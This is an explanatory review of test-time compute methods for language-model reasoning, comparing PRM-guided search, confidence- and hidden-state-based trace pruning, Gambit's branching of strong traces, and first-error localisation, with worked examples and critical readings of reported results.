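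The rule can fail even when it is a sensible way to find the candidate with the highest PRM score, because that candidate often isn't the best one. Greedy search has the same problem. Going from 6 candidates to 20 more than tripled its token use and lowered its accuracy by 0.4 points. At least one of the model's eight independent traces was correct on 79.8% of questions, but the PRM picked a correct one on only 72.7%.

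### Why the scores mislead a search

Cinquin and colleagues checked how well the PRM's scores predicted whether the final answer would be right. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was higher on the two collections of problems used to train the PRM than on the others, but there was no such difference about 30 steps before the end.

Some of the decline with distance would occur even with a perfect PRM, because the outcome is still uncertain early in a trace. Suppose half of all prefixes have a 40% chance of success and half have a 60% chance. Even if a PRM's scores matched those chances exactly, their correlation with the outcome would be only 0.2. If the chances were 10% and 90%, the correlation would be 0.8. The fall from 0.5 to 0.37 therefore doesn't prove that the PRM makes bigger mistakes early on. The failure of extra sampling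 to help is better evidence, since a search guided by accurate estimates should benefit from more candidates.

The pattern fits the ranking of the methods. In this experiment, MCTS used PRM scores only from completed solutions, where they were most reliable, and it had the best average rank of any search method. Greedy search relied on every intermediate score. Beam search fell between the two, since it can keep a good prefix that gets a low score if the prefix stays in the top four.

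*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) explains mathematically why choosing the prefix with the highest PRM score is risky. It treats the score as the prefix's true value plus a systematic bias and random noise. A prefix is "viable" if it can still lead to a correct answer, and a dead end if it can't. The search picks a dead end whenever one has a score inflated enough to beat every viable candidate, and each additional dead end adds another chance of this.

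For example, suppose one viable candidate has a true value two standard deviations of scoring noise above that of every dead end. A single dead end will score higher than the viable candidate about 8% of the time. With seven dead ends, at least one will score higher about 29% of the time. More sampling can also add viable candidates, so it isn't always harmful. But when a model rarely finds a good next step, most of the extra candidates are dead ends. This may also explain why Snell and colleagues saw beam search get worse on easy questions as its budget grew, although dead ends should have been less common on those questions.

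The risk of choosing a dead end also accumulates with each step. If a greedy search has a 2% chance of choosing one at each step, it has only a 45% chance of avoiding them for 40 steps. A wider beam helps because the search then fails only if several dead ends outrank every viable candidate at the same step, but Joo and Klabjan show that it does not remove the problem.

This account suits short solutions better than long reasoning traces. A reasoning model can notice an error and start again, so hardly any prefix rules out a correct answer, and a bad choice often wastes tokens without making the final answer wrong. The mathematics also assumes, without deriving it, that early scores are noisier.

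Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to keep a varied set of prefixes. Their rule adds up the PRM scores of the selected prefixes and subtracts a penalty for similarity, because similar prefixes probably share the same scoring error. In other words, it chooses the set of m prefixes with the highest value of:

(sum of scores) − B · √(sum of similarities over all pairs, including each prefix with itself)

With B = 0.5 and m = 2, two identical prefixes that each score 0.9 have a total of 1.8 and a penalty of 1, leaving 0.8. Two unrelated prefixes with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 have a total of 1.7 and a penalty of 0.71, leaving 0.99, so the rule selects them. Joo and Klabjan report that this rule improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average and outperformed the other methods in 14 of 16 settings, without retraining.

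### Scoring the reliability of the score

Another response is to train the PRM to estimate its own reliability. The model that Li and colleagues trained gives two numbers for each prefix: an expected success rate μ, and a concentration κ that is higher when the estimate is more trustworthy. Together they give a margin of error:

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

With μ = 0.7, a prefix with a concentration of 4 has a margin of 0.20, and one with a concentration of 99 has a margin of 0.05. An ordinary PRM would give both prefixes the same score and no margin.

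Li and colleagues used these margins to divide a budget of up to 16 candidate solutions. The system generates a small batch and stops if the low end of the leading solution's range is above the high end of every other solution's range. Otherwise, it takes the most promising of the other solutions, cuts it at the first step that looks bad, or at the most uncertain step if none looks bad, and samples new continuations from there.

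Li and colleagues tested two scoring models on four mathematics benchmarks, mostly with problems that include images. Compared with ordinary best-of-16, the full system used 17–34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. Redirecting compute to uncertain prefixes saved tokens, but it improved accuracy only when combined with early stopping. Without early stopping, accuracy was lower than best-of-16 in six of eight comparisons and tied in the other two. Li and colleagues suggest that the additional candidates led an imperfect scorer to make worse choices, the effect Joo and Klabjan describe.

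The reliability estimate seemed to matter. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a margin calculated from an ordinary PRM's score alone, accuracy fell in all eight comparisons.

### Cutting back where the candidates agree

Huang and colleagues separate two decisions that most searches combine. The value of a candidate, which comes from a PRM or from the model's own confidence, determines *which* candidates to continue. The disagreement among the candidates determines *how many* to continue. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Allocation, measures disagreement among the B candidates for the next step as:

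U = (2 / (B(B − 1))) · Σ over pairs i < j of (1 − cos(e_i, e_j))

Here e_i is the model's internal representation of candidate i, taken at its last token, so measuring disagreement requires almost no extra compute. For three candidates, pairwise cosine similarities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 give U = 0.03, while similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 give U = 0.40.

At each depth, the system rescales U so that the prefix with the least disagreement gets 0 and the one with the most gets 1. It then applies two rules wherever the result is below a threshold, set at 0.5 in the main tests:

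- **Pruning:** keep only the two candidates with the highest value, instead of all four.
- **Budgeting:** sample two next steps from each of them, instead of four.

Where both rules apply, 16 possible next steps become four. Above the threshold, the search continues at full width.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with two models, two kinds of search, two sources of value and three mathematics benchmarks, for a total of 24 comparisons. The table shows some of them. "Confidence" is the average log-probability of the tokens the model has written.

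| Model and search | Source of value | Benchmark | Accuracy without → with | Tokens per question without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MCTS | Confidence | MATH-500 | 88.0% → 89.0% | 134,470 → 14,120 |
| Qwen3-32B, MCTS | PRM | MATH-500 | 84.0% → 84.0% | 27,810 → 18,100 |
| Qwen3-32B, beam | Confidence | MATH-500 | 86.7% → 85.0% | 10,050 → 7,520 |
| Qwen3-32B, beam | Confidence | AIME 2024 | 33.3% → 40.0% | 33,610 → 24,500 |
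| Qwen3-32B, MCTS | Confidence | AIME 2024 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 62,770 → 43,530 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MCTS | PRM | MATH-500 | 63.0% → 65.0% | 17,630 → 10,930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, beam | PRM | AIME 2024 | 8.9% → 6.7% | 20,820 → 18,130 |

Token use fell in all 24 comparisons, by 10% to 90%. Accuracy rose in ten, fell in ten and stayed the same in four. The method therefore mainly saves compute, and there is little sign that it improves accuracy on mathematics. The smaller Llama model lost accuracy more often than it gained.

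The 90% reduction in tokens is so large in large part because the baseline was unusually wasteful. Confidence-guided MCTS used 134,470 tokens per question on MATH-500, more than twice as many as it used on the much harder AIME problems. Plain beam search with the same model, also guided by confidence, scored 86.7% with 10,050 tokens, fewer than MCTS used even after the reduction. When a PRM guided the search instead, the reduction for MCTS on MATH-500 was 35%.

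The results were better outside mathematics. On everyday reasoning questions and a block-stacking task, accuracy rose by 4.7 to 7.7 points in all four comparisons, while token use fell by 10–22%. The block-stacking percentages match a test of 37 problems, which would make each gain there two problems. Part of the improvement may also come from the final majority vote, since pruning changes how many traces vote.

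The method also works in a reduced form when a model's internal representations are unavailable. With GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues measured disagreement by how much the candidates' PRM scores varied. This cut beam search's token use by 25–48% and changed accuracy by no more than one point.

It is less clear that disagreement identifies the right places to cut. When Huang and colleagues raised the threshold on grade-school problems so that the search trimmed more steps, token use kept falling and accuracy stayed about the same. The original search may have been too wide for those problems, and a uniformly narrower one might have done just as well. Rescaling also makes the threshold relative, so the prefix with the least disagreement always falls below it, even at a depth where all the candidates differ widely.

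Huang and colleagues justify smaller budgets by assuming that steps with similar representations leave the model about equally unsure of its final answer. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail for steps that differ in one digit or sign, such as "16 × 5 = 80" and "16 × 5 = 70". If the measure treats such steps as near-duplicates, the search will keep two candidates and rely on the value score to choose them. A poor PRM can therefore do the most damage where the method has narrowed the search.

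### Choosing which steps to check

Qu's system saves PRM calls by checking only some of the proposed steps. It relies on the model writing each step in a fixed format, as an operation with explicit arguments, such as "multiply" with 16 and 5. Ordinary software can then reject steps that use undefined symbols or contradict known constraints.

The system ranks the remaining steps by adding two numbers. One is the distance between the state a step would lead to and the goal, measured with the model's internal representations. The other is a correction from a small network, which Qu trained to put steps the PRM had accepted ahead of steps it had rejected at the same point. The system then sends the top k steps to the PRM, where, within fixed limits:

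k = k_base · (1 + β(σ/σ̄ − 1))

σ is the spread of the ranking scores at this point in the trace and σ̄ is the average spread. If k_base is 4 and β is 1, a point with twice the average spread gets eight checks, and one with half the average gets two.

Qu added the parts one at a time to see what each contributed on 500 MATH problems:

| Version | PRM calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every proposed step | 64.0 | 45.0% |
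| Reject invalid steps first | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Also rank by distance, with a fixed number of checks | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Full system | 44.8 | 55.2% |

Compared with the row above it, the last row both varies the number of checks and adds the learned correction to the ranking. The final gain of 3.4 points may therefore come partly from ranking the steps better, which makes it weaker evidence for adaptive placement.

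The formula for k also seems to work against its purpose. Qu wants more checks when several steps are nearly tied, but near-ties produce a small spread, which leads to fewer checks under the formula. A point with one clear favourite and several poor alternatives can have a large spread and get more checks. The rule may still work for some other reason, but the results don't show that it finds the difficult decisions.

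### Choosing a search strategy for each problem

*What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, ICML 2026) lets the model choose how to search. For each problem, the model follows prompts to write a short plan, select tools such as self-reflection or a numerical check, and pick a strategy such as best-of-N, beam search or lookahead. Lookahead tries out a few steps beyond each candidate before committing to one. The model does all this ten times, and the final answer is the solution whose steps have the highest average PRM score. The model needs no additional training.

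The PRM comes from the same Qwen series as the one Cinquin and colleagues used, but Bilal and colleagues treat its score as a check on whether each step is valid, not as the chance of reaching the right answer. A trace can therefore score well if its steps are correct but never reach the answer. They acknowledge that the PRM sometimes gives higher scores to reasoning that is locally correct but wrong overall, especially on the hardest problems.

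On MATH-500, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 43.8% with a single direct answer to 65.4%, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 71.2% to 81.4%. On AIME 2024, the Llama model solved three problems instead of one, and the Qwen model solved four instead of two. Choosing strategies without repeated attempts added only about three points on MATH-500, and having the PRM choose among ten direct answers added less than one.

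Bilal and colleagues' tests of fixed settings suggest that adaptive strategy selection may not be essential, despite that last comparison. With the Qwen model, they also ran ordinary step-by-step reasoning several times and had the PRM choose among the solutions. Five attempts scored 81.4%, the same as the full agent, and ten scored 81.2%. Ten direct answers scored only 72.0%. A difference in prompts may explain this, but the gap is large for two such similar procedures.

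The efficiency claim has a similar weakness. Bilal and colleagues say that a fixed strategy needs 1.31 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per problem to reach 81.4%. In their detailed results, however, the five-attempt version reached the same accuracy with 5.93 × 10¹² operations, about 1/22 as many. The agent therefore spares developers the search for a good setting, but a simple setting was just as accurate on this benchmark. On AIME 2024, the agent beat the best fixed setting by one problem out of 30.

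The agent's choices also varied little by subject. In each of the seven MATH-500 subjects, the Qwen model chose lookahead for 32–37% of problems and beam search for 1–2%. It may have adapted to individual problems within each subject, but choosing strategies in fixed proportions, regardless of the problem, would have produced much the same totals.

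## Moving compute from weak traces to strong ones

PRM-guided searches build a tree step by step and run a second model to score it. Some other methods start dozens or hundreds of traces at once and score them as they run, using signals the reasoning model already produces. The simplest of these only end weak traces. Yang and colleagues' algorithm, Gambit, also copies strong traces to fill the freed places.

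### Ending traces when confidence drops

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, which uses the same token confidence as DeepLook. This confidence is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token. DeepConf averages it over a sliding window of the last 2,048 tokens and scores each trace by its lowest window average, because one low-confidence stretch can ruin a trace whose overall average looks fine.

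For each question, the system works as follows:

1. It generates 16 complete traces and records the lowest window of each.
2. It sets a threshold from those scores. The stricter version, DeepConf-low, uses the level that only the top 10% of the 16 traces reached. DeepConf-high uses the level that 90% reached.
3. It starts more traces and ends each one as soon as its current window falls below the threshold.
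4. It takes a vote, weighted by confidence, among the traces that pass. It stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the total weight or when the number of traces reaches a limit.

A tenth of 16 is 1.6, so one or two traces determine DeepConf-low's threshold for the whole question.

With a limit of 512 traces, DeepConf-low used 44–85% fewer tokens than a vote among 512 complete traces, even counting the tokens in traces it stopped early. That range covers three models and four mathematics competitions. Accuracy rose by up to 7.8 points in eight of the 12 comparisons and fell by less than a point in three. Fu and colleagues attribute the drops to questions on which the model is confident but wrong.

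DeepConf-high saved 19–59% of the tokens with almost no change in accuracy. It should stop only about one new trace in ten early, so most of its saving must come from the 95% rule. That rule sets how much compute each question gets and doesn't select among traces.

### Ending traces when memory runs out

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, argue that confidence is an unreliable guide and use the model's hidden states instead. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes for a token. Their method, STEP, takes the last layer's hidden state at each blank line and passes it to a small two-layer network, which estimates the probability that the trace will end in the right answer. A trace's score is the average of these estimates so far.

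To train the network, Liang and colleagues sampled solutions to older HMMT problems and took 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong traces from each reasoning model. They labelled every step of a right trace as good and every step of a wrong trace as bad. They acknowledge that these labels are noisy, since many steps in wrong traces are sound. The network can still learn something useful, because a step equally common in right and wrong traces should get a middling score.

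STEP ends a trace only when the graphics processor's memory is full. Each running trace needs memory for its KV cache, and when none is left, the serving software normally suspends some traces and rebuilds their caches later. STEP instead removes the trace with the lowest average score and continues the others. In a test with 64 traces per problem and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, self-consistency spent 1,526 seconds waiting and 1,256 seconds generating. STEP spent no time waiting and 1,024 seconds generating. DeepConf spent 263 seconds waiting and 1,406 seconds generating, with nearly half of the generation time used for its 16 warm-up traces.

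Across three models and six benchmarks, STEP cut the total time by 45–70% on average compared with self-consistency, and accuracy rose by 0.4 to 7.5 points. Pruning saved the time, but the higher accuracy seems to come from using the network's scores to weight the vote. Liang and colleagues also let all 64 traces finish and used the scores only for weighting. On all six combinations of model and benchmark that they tested this way, the weighted vote was at least as accurate as STEP with pruning, and on one it was 2.5 points better.

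### Replacing weak traces with copies of strong ones

Pruning can only choose among traces that the model has already started. If few of them are on the right path, a perfect filter leaves few votes and an increasingly idle processor. Gambit keeps the number of traces constant:

1. The system starts C traces.
2. After each step, the scorer rates the new hidden state, and the system updates the trace's running average. In the main tests, the scorer is STEP's network.
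3. Nothing else happens during a warm-up of w tokens. New branches must also write w tokens of their own before the system can copy them.
4. At regular intervals, the system ranks the traces. It removes the K with the lowest averages and starts one new branch from each of the K highest that have passed the warm-up. The originals keep running, and each branch shares its parent's KV cache.
5. When a trace finishes, a new branch from a high-ranking trace takes its place.
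6. Once C traces have finished, or none are left running, the system adds up the scores behind each answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

The running average after step n is:

s̄(n) = s̄(n − 1) + (score of step n − s̄(n − 1)) / n

Suppose five traces are working on the pen problem, C is 5, K is 2 and all five have passed the warm-up. Trace A has an average of 0.70 after nine steps. Its tenth step scores 0.90, so its average becomes 0.70 + 0.20/10 = 0.72. The ranking then gives this round:

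| Trace | Average score | What the system does | Final answers and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | Continues it and starts a copy | 4 (0.75) and 4 (0.77) |
| B | 0.61 | Continues it and starts a copy | 14 (0.52) and 14 (0.49) |
| C | 0.48 | Continues it | 14 (0.41) |
| D | 0.35 | Removes it | None |
| E | 0.22 | Removes it | None |

Five traces are running both before and after the round. In the final vote, three traces with a total weight of 1.42 give the answer 14, and two with a total weight of 1.52 give 4. The system therefore returns 4, whereas a plain majority vote would have returned 14.

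A running average responds slowly to late mistakes. If a trace averages 0.70 over 200 steps and then scores 0.10 on each of the next 20, its average only falls to 0.645, and it may still rank near the top. DeepConf's sliding window would respond much sooner to a similar fall in confidence. But using an average makes it less likely that one awkward paragraph will end a good trace.

### Keeping memory evictions out of the search

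Gambit can also run out of memory, and then the serving software has to evict a trace. This causes a problem for any system that tries to keep its pool full. Suppose memory fills up in the example and the software evicts E. The search is down to four traces, so it starts another copy of A. That copy needs memory too, so the software evicts D, and the search copies a top trace again. Before long, most of the pool descends from one or two prefixes, whether or not those prefixes were correct.

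Yang and colleagues prevent this by keeping two lists. The memory manager's list has only the traces that hold memory, while the search's list also includes evicted traces, which they call ghosts. A ghost generates no tokens, but it still counts towards C, so its eviction doesn't trigger a new copy. It stays in the ranking until it falls into the lowest K, when the system removes it in an ordinary swap. The search's list therefore stays at C traces, but fewer than C may be running at any moment.

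Scoring and managing the tree took less than 1% of the running time with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2026.

### Does Gambit dominate the alternatives?

Yang and colleagues tested Gambit with three open models: Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus. They allowed 256 traces per problem and set K to 16, the ranking interval to 200 tokens and the warm-up to 12,000 tokens. They compared Gambit with self-consistency, DeepConf, STEP and Slim-SC, which ends traces that are too similar to others.

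The most striking result came from the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 65.0% on HMMT 2024 with Gambit, compared with 50.8% for self-consistency, 58.3% for DeepConf and 61.7% for STEP. Yang and colleagues say that Gambit "strictly dominates existing baselines", which should mean that it is never worse than the baselines and is better in at least one case. The table compares Gambit's accuracy with that of the best baseline in each case.

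| Benchmark | Qwen3, 4B | DeepSeek-R1, 8B | Phi-4, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 90.0 vs 90.0 (DeepConf) | 85.8 vs 83.3 (three methods) | 88.3 vs 87.5 (STEP) |
| AIME 2026 | 88.3 vs 87.5 (STEP) | 85.0 vs 84.2 (DeepConf) | 90.0 vs 90.0 (STEP) |
| HMMT 2024 | 65.0 vs 61.7 (STEP) | 65.6 vs 63.3 (STEP) | 58.3 vs 57.5 (DeepConf) |
| HMMT 2025 | 67.5 vs 66.7 (DeepConf, STEP) | 75.8 vs 75.8 (STEP) | 75.8 vs 75.0 (STEP) |
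| GPQA Diamond | 70.2 vs 68.2 (self-consistency) | 68.2 vs 68.7 (DeepConf) | 77.1 vs 76.7 (STEP) |

Gambit has the highest accuracy in 11 of the 15 cases and ties in three. It trails only on GPQA with the 8-billion-parameter model, where DeepConf is more accurate and uses fewer tokens (1.68 million compared with Gambit's 2.21 million). Many of Gambit's leads are tiny. On a 30-problem competition, 0.8 points is about a quarter of a problem, a difference that sampling error can easily produce.

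Gambit used the fewest tokens in only ten of the 15 cases. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it used 4.21 million tokens on AIME 2025, compared with 3.71 million for STEP, and it also used more than STEP on AIME 2026. STEP was faster in ten of the 15 cases, including all five with Phi-4, where Gambit took 28–36% longer. Gambit copies long prefixes, so it has more long traces to finish, which takes time even when it uses fewer tokens overall.

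The comparison with STEP is the most informative about placement because both methods use the same scorer and Gambit adds copying. Gambit was more accurate than STEP in 12 cases and tied in three, with an average lead of 1.4 points. With a different scorer that reads a trace's whole sequence of hidden states, Gambit led in all ten comparisons, by 0.8 to 7.7 points. Results this consistent are hard to attribute to chance. But Gambit also differs from STEP in pruning on a schedule and giving later steps more weight in the vote.

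The claimed token savings are less certain. The largest, 68.5%, comes from Phi-4 on HMMT 2025, where self-consistency used 5.56 million tokens and Gambit used 1.75 million. But 256 traces with a 12,000-token warm-up would come to 3.07 million tokens before any branching. Some traces finish before the warm-up ends, and memory evictions may stop others, but independent traces on this benchmark averaged nearly 22,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues don't say whether Gambit's total includes text from pruned traces, as Fu and colleagues' counts for DeepConf do. If it doesn't, the real saving is smaller.

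For all three models, the GPQA token counts for the self-consistency, Slim-SC and DeepConf baselines are four times those that Liang and colleagues reported for 64 traces, after rounding. This suggests that someone multiplied the earlier figures instead of running 256 traces. Multiplying would overstate DeepConf's token use, because it needs only 16 warm-up traces no matter how many traces follow.

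A budget of 256 traces is also generous. Self-consistency with the 4-billion-parameter model scored 86.7% on AIME 2025 both in Liang and colleagues' tests with 64 traces and in Yang and colleagues' test with 256. On the same benchmark, DeepConf reached 90.0% with 0.84 million tokens, while Gambit used 3.07 million to reach the same score. Gambit saved half the tokens of a 256-trace vote, but a 64-trace vote would have saved three quarters of them with no loss of accuracy.

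### Copies are not independent votes

A vote is useful because different traces make different mistakes. Two branches from one prefix share every mistake in it, so they give less evidence than two separate traces. Gambit creates similar traces by design, whereas *DeepPrune* (2025) and Slim-SC try to remove them. *DeepPrune* reports that more than 80% of pairs of parallel traces reach the same answer, and treats this as waste to prune.

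A standard formula shows how much correlation can reduce the value of a sample:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of traces and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula to voting and calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. At the same correlation, 256 attempts would be equivalent to only 3.3.

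Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, caution against using the formula in this way. It shows how precisely a set of samples estimates a success rate, whereas a vote converges on the model's most common answer, which can be wrong even if every sample is independent. They also note that attempts with a long shared prefix are more alike than attempts that branch early. The formula is therefore a reason for caution about Gambit's 256 votes, but it can't predict how accurate the vote will be.

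A small example shows the trade-off more directly. Suppose 60% of prefixes are good, every continuation of a good prefix is right, and every continuation of a bad one gives the same wrong answer. The chance that a majority vote among nine traces is right depends on where the traces come from:

| Source of the nine traces | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|
| Nine independent prefixes | 73.3% |
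| Three random prefixes, three continuations each | 64.8% |
| One random prefix, nine continuations | 60.0% |
| One prefix from a scorer that picks a good one 80% of the time | 80.0% |

Copying without a good scorer makes the vote worse. Copying from one prefix improves the vote here only if the scorer picks a good prefix more than 73.3% of the time. Weighting the votes doesn't fix a bad choice, because a scorer that overrates a prefix may well overrate all its descendants too.

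Real continuations can correct an inherited mistake. Yang and colleagues describe an example from AIME 2025. Two diameters at right angles cut a disk, 25 randomly placed chords cut it further, and the model must work out how many regions there will be on average. One high-scoring trace calculated that the diameters add 3 regions and the chords add 200, and answered 203. It left out the one region that the undivided disk counts as. A branch from this trace inherited 31,404 tokens and wrote 3,649 more. It also reached 203 at first, then checked the formula with no chords, got 3 regions instead of 4, and corrected the answer to 204. Another branch from the same trace ended with a different wrong answer, 559/3.

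That run started with 256 traces, created 1,339 branches and pruned 1,083 traces. Of the 256 that finished, 42 (16.4%) had the right answer, compared with 6.6% in the 512-trace run without branching. The right answer won the weighted vote by 24.02 to 21.81. The traces with that answer had an average weight of 0.57, so four fewer of them would have reversed the result.

This is one of the two hard problems that Yang and colleagues used to motivate their method. Putting all 64 continuations on the top-ranked prefix had given a success rate of 39.1%. The full algorithm gets a smaller increase on the disk problem, but it spreads its compute over many prefixes, so one misleading score can't decide the whole result.

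### A uniform opening

During the warm-up, Gambit gives every trace the same compute. Yang and colleagues chose a long warm-up because early scores are noisy and branching from a weak partial trace can reduce accuracy. But this means Gambit can't shift compute between traces during the part that Liao and colleagues found most predictive of the answer.

The warm-up also takes up much of a typical trace. On AIME 2025, independent traces averaged about 23,500 tokens with the 4-billion-parameter model, 26,400 with the 8-billion-parameter one and 16,600 with Phi-4. On GPQA, the averages were between 8,900 and 11,900, so a typical trace finishes before it can be copied. Gambit's gains on GPQA may therefore come more from the weighted vote than from moving compute between traces.

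*Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson, 2026) found that confidence gave almost no information about a trace's quality in the first 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, so it would be little help in choosing between traces that early. By 4,096 tokens, it gave a little. Weighting votes by confidence in the first 4,096 tokens raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 0.91 points, compared with 1.71 points for confidence scores from full traces.

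Ren and colleagues explain why such a weak signal can matter. For a large number M of independent complete traces, the chance that the vote is right is roughly:

P(vote is right) ≈ Φ(√M · μ / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the average amount each trace adds to the right answer's lead over its strongest rival, and σ is the spread of those contributions. If M is 200 and μ/σ is −0.05, the wrong answer is slightly ahead on average, and the vote is right 24% of the time. A weak signal that moves μ/σ to +0.05 raises this to 76%. The same shift from −0.50 to −0.40 changes almost nothing, because the wrong answer still wins nearly every time.

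Ren and colleagues' method, Prefix-Guided Sampling, generates 4,096-token openings, ranks them by confidence and completes the top 30%. With the Qwen model, a budget of 300,000 tokens covers either about 16 complete traces or about 36 openings, of which about 11 are completed. They report that the method generally beat confidence-based voting at the same token budget. It discards traces only once and never copies them, so apart from the selection, the finished traces remain independent samples from the model.

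Training a scorer seems to make earlier selection possible. In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared several signals by pausing 64 traces at 2,048 tokens and keeping the eight with the best scores. Random selection would leave the traces' average accuracy unchanged. Selecting by raw confidence raised it in 14 of 20 model-benchmark combinations, mostly by small amounts, but lowered it on all four mathematics competitions with the largest model, gpt-oss-20b.

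Bi and colleagues' own scorer, STOP, did better than random selection in all 20. It appends a few special tokens to the opening, and a small trained add-on to the model turns the result into a score. To make the training labels, they sampled continuations from each opening, typically 32, and counted how many were right. These labels describe the opening itself, whereas STEP labels every step with the result of the whole trace. On AIME 2025, STOP raised gpt-oss-20b's average accuracy from 71.0% to 75.4%. These are averages over the traces each method kept, and a vote among eight traces can still be less accurate than a vote among 64.

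*Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) measured how hidden states move as a trace develops, after averaging them over blocks of 500 tokens. Net change is the distance from the first block to the last, divided by the number of blocks, and cumulative change is the total distance travelled between successive blocks. If a state moved along a line by +2, −1 and +2, the distance from first to last would be 3 and the cumulative change would be 5. Correct traces tended to have a larger net change and a smaller cumulative change, so their hidden states took a more direct path.

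To test early selection, Vilas and colleagues started five traces, measured both quantities at 2,000 tokens and had a small classifier choose one trace to finish. They compared its answer with a majority vote among all five. Across three models and three benchmarks, the single trace used 61% fewer tokens on average and was more accurate in seven of nine comparisons, losing the other two by 0.5 and 1.3 points. The average accuracy gain is 2.5 points in their results table but 2.1 in their text.

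That result is surprisingly good for such an early choice. Even at 4,000 tokens, the signals ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one only slightly over 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The ranking test also appears to pool traces from different questions, so part of the signal may reflect which questions are easy, which doesn't help to choose among five traces of the same question. On AIME 2025, the gains of 3.3 to 6.7 points amount to one or two problems, and the benchmark provides only 150 traces per model for the classifier.

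## Finding the first error and resuming from it

Gambit and similar methods act while traces are still running. A system can also let a trace finish. If the system then detects that the answer is wrong, it can locate the first wrong step, keep the prefix before that step and generate again from there.

Suppose the pen problem has two more conditions: two of the pens don't work, and the school sells any left over for 30 pence each. A model writes five steps:

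1. 7 × 12 = 84 pens bought.
2. 84 − 2 = 82 pens that work.
3. 16 × 5 = 70 pens given out.
4. 82 − 70 = 12 pens left.
5. 12 × 30 = 360 pence.

Step 3 should give 80, which leaves 2 pens and 60 pence. The arithmetic in steps 4 and 5 is correct but uses a wrong number. The table assumes 20 tokens per step, a 50% chance of getting step 3 right, a 95% chance at every other step, and a model that never rechecks its prefix.

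| Where generation resumes | Tokens per attempt | Chance of a right answer | Tokens per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (full restart) | 100 | 0.407 | 246 |
| Step 2 (one step too early) | 80 | 0.429 | 187 |
| Step 3 (the error) | 60 | 0.451 | 133 |
| Step 4 (one step too late) | 40 | 0 | No right answers |

Cutting too late is worse than cutting too early, because it keeps the 70 and wastes the whole attempt rather than a few tokens. Suppose the system picks step 3 with probability q on each attempt and step 4 otherwise. It then uses fewer tokens per right answer than full restarts only if q is above 0.44. If locating the error takes another 30 tokens each time, q must be above 0.77.

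### How well models find their own errors

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tests whether models can locate their own errors. In its method, Thought-ICS, the model writes one step per paragraph, each with a single observation, calculation or deduction. After a wrong answer, the model sees its steps as a numbered list and must name the first one it can't justify from the problem and the earlier steps, without solving the problem again. The software cuts the trace there and the model continues, for up to ten rounds.

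Samanta and colleagues tested eight models, from 3 to 120 billion parameters, on six sets of mathematics, science and commonsense questions. To locate the first error in each trace, they had three Claude models each pick the first wrong step, then took the majority choice, or the median if all three differed. The three agreed fully on only 68% of traces, so this reference is uncertain. The eight models cut at or before the reference error 65.5% of the time. That figure was 47.5% when the same text had no numbered steps and the models had to quote the faulty passage.

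Much of that difference seems to come from the format of the reply. The software couldn't use 26.9% of the quotations, mostly because they didn't match the text, but only 0.8% of the step numbers were unusable. On traces where both formats worked, models with at least 14 billion parameters cut too late 25% of the time with numbered steps and 30% without them. Numbering therefore still improves the models' judgement, but by less than the headline difference.

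Continuations from a prefix without errors were 2.7 times as likely to be right as those from a prefix that still contained an error. Some of that gap may arise because models locate errors more easily on easier problems, but one of the paper's examples shows how an error left in the prefix can itself lead to a wrong answer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had to find the distance between two parallel lines in space. At step 3, it chose to project a connecting vector onto a vector perpendicular to the lines, which is the wrong method because there are many such vectors. It first located the error at step 4, where it had picked one of them. When it resumed from there, it picked a different vector and got another wrong answer. It then located the error at step 3, dropped the method and found the right distance, 7.

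With a perfect checker that told each model when its answer was wrong, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points. On AIME problems, gpt-oss-120b went from 32% to 59%, while a vote among ten samples reached 43% without a checker. A fair comparison would let the same checker pick a right answer from several fresh attempts. The models generated 3 to 12 times as many tokens during correction as in their first response, enough for several such attempts. Repeated attempts with a perfect checker especially inflate accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing alone often finds the right option. Keeping the prefixes saved about 30% of the tokens that full regeneration would have used, but it remains unclear whether it also made a right answer more likely than a restart would have.

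### The price of detection

Without the perfect checker, the gains shrink. When Thought-ICS runs alone, the model writes questions about its own solution, answers them without seeing the solution, and then judges whether the solution is correct. This check caught 59% of wrong answers and accepted 89% of right ones. Accuracy changed by −0.4 to +3.9 points for the six Llama and Qwen models, and rose by 15.9 and 22.2 points for the two gpt-oss models. Thought-ICS clearly beat Self-Refine, an older method that rewrites the whole solution after a critique, on only two models, by 3.7 points each.

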